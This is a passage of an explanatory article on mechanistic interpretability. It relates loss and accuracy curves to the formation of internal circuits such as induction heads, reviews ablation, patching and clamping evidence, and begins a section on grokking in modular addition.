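# Linking training curves to changes in the internal circuits of neural networks

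## Training curves, internal components and what it takes to connect them

A training curve plots a single number against the steps of a neural network's training. The number is usually the network's prediction error, but it can also be accuracy on a test or a measure of how the error varies with the weights. Such curves are easy to record but omit most of what happens in training, since each step adjusts millions or billions of weights and adds only one point to the curve. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the computations inside networks, record which internal parts carry out a given behaviour and when those parts formed during training. Researchers who compare this record with the training curve want to know when a bump, drop or plateau in the curve corresponds to a change in those parts.

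The question matters in practice because developers test unfinished models and want to know what the finished ones will do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests on an intermediate version give limited assurance about the final one.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token at each position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and is small enough to show what each part does.

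At each token's position the network holds a list of numbers, the residual stream. The list begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer then adds its own output:

new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The final stream is therefore the token's initial code plus everything the layers added, so it makes sense to ask how much any one part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. In the toy network, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", so the stream there carries both words. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream. One neuron in the toy network responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and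 raises the score for "Prize".

That score is a logit. The network produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts them all into probabilities, and the conversion is far from linear. The logit difference is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. If those are the only two possible answers, raising the difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.27 to 0.73. The same increase from 4 to 6 raises it only from 0.98 to just under 1.

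A component is any part of a network that researchers can examine separately, such as a head, a neuron or a layer. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular behaviour, as the head and the neuron do for "Nobel Peace Prize". Real networks have far more components that could belong to a circuit. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open language models released for this kind of research. The smallest has 48 attention heads, and the largest has 1,440.

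### Loss, checkpoints and seeds

Training lowers the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Loss curves usually plot the aggregate loss, which is the average over all tokens. If one token in a thousand goes from a loss of 5 to a loss of 0.1 within a few steps, the aggregate loss falls by only about 0.005, too little to notice in a noisy curve. A change concentrated in a short stretch of training is called a transition (the term implies nothing about physics here). Because most transitions are too small to show in the aggregate loss, as Barez and colleagues warn, a smooth curve is not evidence that none occurred.

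To examine the network as it was earlier in training, researchers need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one training step. With checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 2,000, they can test whether a given head copied "Nobel" at each step.

Researchers also need to know which parts of a result are due to chance. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights, the order of its data, or both. Two runs that differ only in their seed may both learn to complete "Nobel Peace", but at different times and with different attention heads, such as the third head of a layer in one run and the seventh in the other.

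### A gradual gain that looks sudden

Suppose a network must give answers ten tokens long and gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. An exact-match score counts an answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right, so it equals the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected number of wrong tokens |
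|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The earlier rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.80, was twice as large but raised exact match by only about 0.1. Someone who plotted only exact match would see a long flat stretch followed by a surge, and might look for a circuit that formed during the surge. But the number of wrong tokens in the same answers falls linearly as per-token accuracy rises.

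In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this arithmetic into a general argument against reports of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that seemed absent in small models and then appeared suddenly and unpredictably in large ones. Those reports plotted ability against model size, but the arithmetic works the same way for training steps. The paper rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. Under exact-match accuracy, the ability seemed to arrive abruptly for answers of four or five digits, but the same answers improved smoothly under token edit distance, which roughly counts wrong tokens. Over 92 per cent of the hand-labelled emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.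 The paper also produced the effect deliberately in a family of image networks. Their reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, yet they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the score counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

Small test sets can make low accuracy look like zero. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, about one answer in a thousand is an exact match, so a test of a hundred questions will probably record none. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, though the curves it predicts resemble the published ones. They claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

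### What later work has answered

The most direct reply tests the same abilities with continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted their test results against the aggregate loss at each checkpoint. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, all three models scored near 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. The break remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option or with the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. However, the Brier score had already been improving before the break. They answer that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task, which is fair, but the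 continuous measures still do not fully agree. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports emergence under both kinds of score, on MMLU and on a test of common-sense questions.

Other critics questioned the statistics. Schaeffer and colleagues found in one count that at most 5 of 39 BIG-Bench metrics ever show emergence, using a score that divides the total gain by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the score is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is a jump of 70 points. This objection weakens the count but doesn't affect the figure of 92 per cent, which comes from the hand-labelled cases.

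Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained small transformers on addition, using hundreds of random seeds per model size, and tested them on problems longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer problems and one that could not. The clusters also appeared with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They found a similar split when they took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, and trained it further on text that included 10 per cent MMLU questions. Some runs ended near zero because they never recovered the answer format, and others ended at the level of guessing or above. A researcher who follows one seed across sizes may therefore see a sudden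 jump where another seed would have shown gradual improvement. The jump is real for that run, but it is weak evidence of the size at which the task becomes learnable.

Those results compare finished models rather than moments in one training run. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some sudden changes during training but not others, and they regard it as an open question which of the others reflect a change of mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces and the dynamics of its vocabulary, as a sign of internal reorganisation. Using continuous measures meets the objection about thresholds, but the paper still infers internal changes from the model's behaviour.

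A network's behaviour can change suddenly, as confirmed by every check on the metric, without a sudden change in any internal component. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually took on a function and their contributions added up, while the whole network's behaviour changed sharply.

### Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

Researchers can look inside a network only at the training steps where someone saved it. Biderman and colleagues saved each Pythia model 154 times, at step 0, at the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so from step 1,000 onwards, neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. That spacing can be too wide to show how induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token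 and predict that the token that followed it will come next. In the models where researchers first saw them form suddenly, they did so between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. If they formed over the same period in a Pythia model, only the checkpoint at step 2,000 would fall within it, and researchers could not tell an abrupt change from a steady one that lasted from step 1,000 to step 3,000.

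Pythia's checkpoints are frequent by the standards of the field. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows early changes in how language models turn the residual stream into logits, lists several model families that were unsuitable for its analysis. Olmo 3's developers released no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first training stage, and SmolLM3's developers released one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens.

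Researchers then thin the checkpoints further to save computing time, and their selection determines which changes they can see. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) uses six Pythia checkpoints for most of its analyses of training: steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The last gap covers 63 per cent of the run, and any change within it would appear as a straight line between two points. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) drops the early checkpoints to keep the spacing even. Even spacing suits its question, but everything that happens before step 1,000 becomes a single jump from an untrained network. As a compromise, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

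A logarithmic axis can mislead. On a plot of a Pythia run from step 1 to step 143,000, the first 512 steps take up just over half the width, although they make up less than 0.5 per cent of training. If a measure improves by the same amount at every step, half of its total gain falls in the last doubling of the step count. That doubling takes up only the final 6 per cent of the axis, so the steady improvement looks like a late surge. A linear axis instead squeezes the first 512 steps into what looks like a vertical line.

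One remedy is to plot the curve against something other than training steps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how a language model acquires syntax, examines whether a stretch of unusually large weight updates could explain the model's sudden change. It replots the change against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the approximate length of their path, and the change stays abrupt on all three axes. The choice of axis also affects whether two models seem to change together. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models acquire an ability after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but their curves mostly line up when plotted against the loss.

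### Removing and replacing components

To find out what a component does, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they replace its output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see what the network loses. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Neither version shows whether a head that matters for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" does so because it handles English, statements of fact or that particular building.

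Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs the network on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's output with the saved version. If the logit difference moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Components that handle English behave alike on both prompts, so patching them has little effect. Repeating the procedure for every component gives a map of where the network carries the landmark information. The effect of a patch is the score on the normal run minus the score on the patched run. Using accuracy as the score brings back the threshold problem, because a component may contribute strongly to the right answer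 without changing which answer the network gives. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference for this reason, though they caution that a patch that simply damages the network can move it too.

Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Both tests use a clean prompt, on which the network behaves as expected, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. A component is necessary if placing its corrupted activation in the clean run breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if placing its clean activation in the corrupted run restores it. Neither result implies the other. In the "Nobel Peace" network, both the head and the neuron are necessary, but only the neuron is sufficient, because its saved activation already includes what the head contributed during the clean run. Sufficiency in this sense therefore assumes that the earlier components have already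 made their contributions.

A stricter test is to check whether the proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, does this by setting every component outside the circuit to zero. In practice, circuits seldom pass such tests fully. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance.

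Redundancy can make tests of necessity misleading. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Language models contain such backup heads, which contribute more when another head fails. They tend to compensate only partially, by about 70 per cent in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so ablation usually still has a visible but reduced effect. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle.

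### Five grades of evidence

Evidence linking a particular training curve to a circuit falls into five grades, ordered roughly from observation to intervention. The order is rough because an experiment that intervenes on training gets a high grade even if it tests only one model with one seed.

1. The curve and the circuit change at the same time. To show this, researchers need a progress measure, a quantity that tracks how far a specific internal mechanism has formed, and they compute it at each checkpoint. The match is suggestive and easy to come by. Much of a network changes within the same early stretch of training, and Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head acquire their functions in a common window. A match in timing cannot pick out the one that moved the curve, nor rule out that the data or the learning rate moved both.

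2. They change together across seeds and model sizes. The most telling case is a run in which the circuit forms late, because the feature of the curve should then arrive late as well. Agreement across the original Pythia sizes is worth less than it seems, since all of them read the same data in the same order and a peculiar batch would reach every model at the same step. Both records have to come from every run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers ten seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model as well as models of other designs, but its measurements are of behaviour, so they establish the regularity of the curve and leave the circuit out.

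3. Removing the component from a checkpoint removes the behaviour. Ablation and patching belong here. They show that the component does the work in that copy of the network, which is a claim about one moment. The network may have first acquired the behaviour by another route and moved it later. Repeating the removal at successive checkpoints narrows the gap, since it should have no effect before the transition and a growing effect through it.

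4. Blocking or speeding the circuit's formation during training shifts the curve. Researchers alter the architecture, the data or the training objective so that the circuit forms sooner, later or never, and then see whether the transition follows. They can also start several continuations from one checkpoint and vary a single factor. This is the first grade that bears on whether the formation of the circuit caused the change in the curve. Its weak point is side effects. An intervention strong enough to block a circuit may slow all learning, so a convincing experiment also shows that unrelated abilities arrive on schedule.

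5. Moving the component's later weights into an earlier checkpoint moves the behaviour. A researcher copies a head's weights from after the transition into the network from before it. If the behaviour appears, the change in those weights was enough to produce it, given the rest of the earlier network. A failure is harder to interpret. The same information can sit in different directions of the residual stream at different checkpoints, so the transplanted head may receive its input in a form that its weights do not fit.

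## The bump in the loss when induction heads form

Few transitions are large enough to show in the aggregate loss, but one appears early in the training of both small and large transformer language models. The loss, which had been falling more and more slowly, drops steeply for a short stretch before its decline slows again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form during this bump. They proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict what comes next. Later researchers have gathered good evidence on how and when the heads form, but it is much less clear whether these heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

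### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

If each word in the text "Ada Quill met Ada" is one token, the natural next token is "Quill". An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and compares it with a key at every position so far. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query, and copies information from them. Two heads in different layers can work together to complete the pattern.

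1. At "Quill", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and copies the code for "Ada" into the stream. It writes this code in directions separate from those that hold "Quill", so the stream there now carries both the word and its predecessor.
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer computes its query from the current token, "Ada".
3. The induction head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Quill" therefore encodes "Ada" and matches the query, so the head attends to "Quill".
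4. The induction head copies the code for "Quill" into the stream at the second "Ada", which raises the logit for "Quill" as the next token.

A head in a one-layer model can't do this. It computes its attention from the current token and the token it might attend to, and nothing at "Quill" yet records that "Ada" came before it. With two layers, the procedure works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training.

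Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Removing a head raises the loss, and he measured how much of that increase he could reverse by keeping the head but replacing its attention with an idealised pattern. Perfect attention to the previous token reversed 99 per cent. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text reversed about 65 per cent, and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one reversed another 10 per cent. The real induction head evidently does more than the four steps above. Other models may use a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an early head that copies the position of the previous "Ada" and a later head that attends one place further on.

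### The loss, the score and the heads in one window

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues averaged over many texts the difference

in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

A more negative score means that the extra text improves the model's predictions more. At a score of −0.4, the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

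They identified the heads with a prefix-matching score. The model reads n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again. For each position in the repeat, the right place to attend is the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one, which lies n − 1 positions back. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes there:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) × sum, for i from n + 1 to 2n, of the attention from position i to position i − n + 1

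Using random tokens rules out heads that rely only on which words tend to occur together. The score covers only steps 2 and 3 of the mechanism, so to count as an induction head, a head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

The researchers trained 34 transformers, one run each, and measured in-context learning and prefix matching at checkpoints. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score grew in magnitude from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over 75 per cent of the final amount developed in that window. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the loss curve had its bump there, the only part of the run where it stopped flattening out. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in the loss, and developed little in-context learning.

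Changes in how well the models predict individual tokens link the bump to copying more specifically than its timing does. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that looks back to the last occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it would produce both changes.

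Other factors could still have caused both the change in the loss curve and the formation of induction heads. In the small models, the transition ran from about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues found that these models' weight decay changed later, at about 5 billion tokens, but the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion, which overlaps with the transition. They saw the same pattern when they trained on a different dataset. They found it hardest to rule out that the models learn to combine layers through the residual stream at this point. Induction heads need this ability, but other mechanisms for in-context learning would need it too and could form at the same time.

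### Changing the architecture and removing heads

If the one-layer models fail only because no earlier head can supply the previous token, supplying it in some other way should give them the jump in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues built "smeared-key" models in which each head mixes neighbouring keys:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns the mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. One layer is then enough for induction, because the key at "Quill" can contain "Ada" from the start. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the transition, and the two-layer version went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. This intervention on training is better evidence than a match in timing, but smeared keys help any mechanism that depends on the previous token. The experiment therefore shows that easy access to the previous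 token causes the jump, but not that induction heads are the only mechanism that uses it.

Olsson and colleagues tested the heads directly by removing them one at a time at many checkpoints, more than 50,000 ablations in all. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. These models have no MLPs, so apart from a final rescaling their logits are a sum of contributions from the heads, and the effect of removing one is easy to interpret. The effect is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because a head may matter through an MLP that processes its output, or removing it may just push the MLP's neurons out of their normal range.

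Removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, as measured by the score. Olsson and colleagues think this happens because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the earlier text, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

They never ran ablations on their large models because of the cost. Their ratings of their own evidence reflect this:

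| Models | Checkpoints per run | Ablations | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 layers, attention only | 200 | Yes | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| 1–6 layers, with MLPs | 200 | Yes | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 14 or 15 | No | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

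The large models' checkpoints were saved at successive doublings of the step count, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there than in the small models. I think even "medium" is generous for the lower right-hand cell, since that rating rests on this coincidence and on the resemblance between large and small models.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Many things besides repetition affect the loss on ordinary text. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a task that depends on induction alone. Their two-layer, attention-only transformers were given two labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third image, which matched one of the two. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The loss first settled on a plateau, where the network split its probability evenly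 between the two labels. The loss then fell almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent.

Researchers developed a method called clamping to find out what delays the fall in loss. It fixes chosen activations throughout training at the values a finished circuit would produce, while the network learns everything else. If the plateau disappears, the clamped parts were causing it.

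A simplified version of their toy model shows the reasoning. Suppose a network's output is a × b × c, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then raises a at a rate of (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the initial rate is about 0.01, and learning stalls because changing one number barely changes the output while the other two are small. If b and c are clamped at 1, the initial rate is 0.9, and a approaches 1 with no plateau.

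Singh and colleagues applied this to a network with one active head in its second layer:

| Clamped from the start | Resulting loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Nearly the same shape |
| All of the first layer's work | A sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The whole matching operation, including the first layer | A smooth decline with no plateau |
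| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's work and copying to the output | Close to a smooth decline |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop in loss. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, one matches the query to the key, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying the label was easy. Researchers often use attention to the previous token as a progress measure for induction circuits, but supplying this attention perfectly from the first training step left the loss curve almost unchanged.

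The same division explains why the full network's loss fell later when the training data had more kinds of character or more possible labels. More kinds of character slowed only the learning of the matching subcircuit, while more labels slowed only the learning of copying.

No single one of the eight second-layer heads in the unrestricted network was essential. Accuracy was about 98 per cent both when the strongest head was removed and when it was the only one kept. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with just one active second-layer head, any of the eight could learn the task, though later than the full network did. The fall in the loss therefore depends on some induction circuit forming, but which head forms it hardly matters. This is strong causal evidence about a small network on an artificial task, but nobody has clamped the same subcircuits throughout the training of a large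 language model.

### Why the change is abrupt

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reduced the network further, to two layers with one attention head each, followed by a classifier. Each sequence contained eight labeled items and then a target item to label, with 32 possible labels. Accuracy on new items rose slowly, then jumped to nearly perfect. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the eight labels in the sequence, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Attention to the previous token and attention from the target to its correct label both appeared at the jump in all six seeds.

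Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a formula that has one parameter for each of the two attention steps. In his analysis of the loss, with N labelled items in the sequence, the target's attention to the correct label is

attention = e^y / (e^y + 2N), where y = m × e^p / (e^p + N)

Here p is the strength of attention to the previous token, and m is the strength of the match. With N = 8 and both parameters at zero, the correct label receives 6 per cent of the attention. Raising only p to 5 does not change this share, raising only m to 5 increases it to 10 per cent, and raising both to 5 increases it to 88 per cent. The loss depends on this attention multiplied by a third parameter, which measures how well the classifier's outputs line up with the labels. Gradient descent on the formula reproduces the slow phase and the jump, although the parameters change continuously.

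The slow phase also prepared the network for the jump. When Reddy used only eight labels, so that every label appeared in every sequence, choosing a label from the context no longer helped and the slow phase vanished. Only two of six seeds learned the task properly. In the successful runs with 32 labels, the classifier had been aligning with the labels during the slow phase, until increasing the attention parameters would lower the loss. A network can therefore learn something that the later drop requires while its training curve is nearly flat.

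Reddy attributes the abruptness to parts that are useful only in combination, as do Singh and colleagues. Neither explanation depends on an unusual batch of data or a change in the learning rate. Reddy cautions that large models may use other mechanisms. Later work on in-context meta-learning, in which a network has to infer a task from examples, found several jumps in succession.

### Predicting when the heads form

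In language models, the training settings largely determine when the heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They defined emergence as the point where the best prefix-matching score begins to climb, and fitted

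updates before emergence = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T ≈ 574,000

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With more tokens per update, induction heads emerge after fewer updates but more total tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size did not significantly improve the prediction. Six of the settings gave similar results with three seeds each.

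Even with a correlation over such a wide range, the formula can be far off in a single case. Each Pythia update uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 390 steps. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) places the emergence window in its Pythia experiments at around steps 1,400 to 1,500. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of emergence, because a score can begin to climb well before its steepest rise.

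Aoyama and colleagues also examined what the text must contain. They varied how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs, which they call frequency, and how often the same second token then follows, which they call reliability. Across 60 models, the heads formed only above a boundary of roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

If one token in ten is such a recurrence, the pair has to repeat about 37 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred is, the pair has to repeat about 89 per cent of the time. The total number of repeated pairs does not by itself predict whether heads form. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although both settings contain equally many repeats.

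The effect of context length depends on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads, the opposite of what Aoyama and colleagues found. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. They suggest that longer natural texts speed learning by adding repeated pairs and tokens per update, while in artificial recall tasks, greater length mainly makes the right item harder to find.

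Their measurements cover the heads and the model's ability to complete repeated sequences, but not whether the bump in the loss moves by the same amount. Accuracy on the repeated sequences rose slightly after the head scores did. The all-or-nothing scoring may explain some of this lag.

### Changing the data to bring the heads forward

Chen and colleagues intervened on the training text. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. That quantity is usually the loss on a test example, but they used a measure of one head's function and considered only that head's weights. This let them score every training example in the emergence window by how much it helped the head form.

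They then retrained Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters with the original data order and seeds. Masking the updates from the highest-scoring examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all versions, so the selected examples mainly affected when they formed.

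Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX source and strings of repeated nonsense. They were spread evenly through training. Examples from steps 1,000 to 1,100 or from steps 1,900 to 2,000 could replace those in the window. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples. This supports the idea that a steady supply of data can produce a sudden change.

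Chen and colleagues also had a language model write programs that generate text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction-head scores by 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the training interval. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model worked better in the 160-million-parameter model than patterns found with the larger model itself.

In-context learning shifted in time with the induction heads, improving sooner when Chen and colleagues duplicated the influential examples and later when they masked them. They call this direct causal evidence for a link between the two, but concede that hidden confounders are possible. For example, training on repetitive text favours any component that exploits repetition, so it could strengthen induction heads and also improve the in-context learning score through other components. Their checks found no visible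 harm to general language modelling or factual recall from the synthetic text, which makes broad disruption less likely but doesn't rule out this confounder. To rule it out, someone would have to add the repetitive text while preventing the heads from forming.

A model whose induction heads form earlier is not always better. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size of 64. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), however, report a lasting benefit from reordering the data in *What Should Data Teach?*. They used influence scores to choose the first 1.2 billion tokens of training text for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 82 billion tokens, the model matched the validation performance that the ordinary run reached after 100 billion.

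### Do induction heads do most in-context learning?

The answer depends partly on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the fall in loss between early and late tokens. Many other researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt. A head that copies repeated names will lower the loss on late tokens but may not help the model with a new task.

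Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads can do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that passed their test on random tokens and also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another head that passed the test matched phrases by category, such as a month followed by an animal, and placed about 65 per cent of its attention on correct earlier examples. These cases make the broad claim plausible, but a few chosen heads cannot show what share of in-context learning such heads perform. The near-constant score after the transition does not show this either, because performance on the 50th token keeps improving and other mechanisms may supply part of the later gain. Olsson and colleagues are more confident in their claim at the transition than at the end of training.

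A rival explanation of few-shot learning is that it depends on function vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that these heads are distinct from induction heads, though the two are correlated. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the paper attributes few-shot learning to function vector heads. However, Chen and colleagues cite ablations by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing induction heads impaired few-shot learning. Both results can hold if few-shot learning uses both kinds of head, but then induction heads need not account for most of it.

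Ablations in other language models give mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing random heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from several small models. This clearly impaired copying in some models but had only a weak effect in the GPT-2 family, where backup heads may have compensated. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. Both studies used artificial sequences, so neither measures how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning on ordinary text.

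In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or meanings, alongside heads that copy single tokens. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. They argue that concept-level heads may matter more widely for in-context learning. This preserves part of the original hypothesis, which included inexact matching, but weakens the case for using a test on random tokens to find the heads responsible for in-context learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) likewise distinguishes the presence of induction patterns from gains in in-context learning.

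A low prefix-matching score or a low count of induction heads is poor evidence that a model cannot copy from its context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tried to prevent induction heads from forming by adding a penalty on prefix matching to the training loss. At two penalty strengths, the prefix-matching score fell, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences by collecting information from neighbouring positions. Resetting the weights of induction heads during training led the models to form more of them than usual. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) built a dedicated copying component into models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied better than ordinary ones but had only 4 induction heads in a test with 128-token sequences, against 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

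## Modular addition, where the circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Induction heads form at about the same time as the bump in the loss, but in small transformers that learn modular addition, the circuit that does the adding starts to form thousands of training steps before test accuracy rises. These networks soon get every training example right but stay near chance on examples they have not seen. Much later, their test accuracy climbs quickly to almost 100 per cent. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this pattern, now called grokking, in *Grokking* (2022). They also found that networks with less training data need more training before they generalise.

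### The task and the network

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add with a modulus of 113. The model takes two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons.

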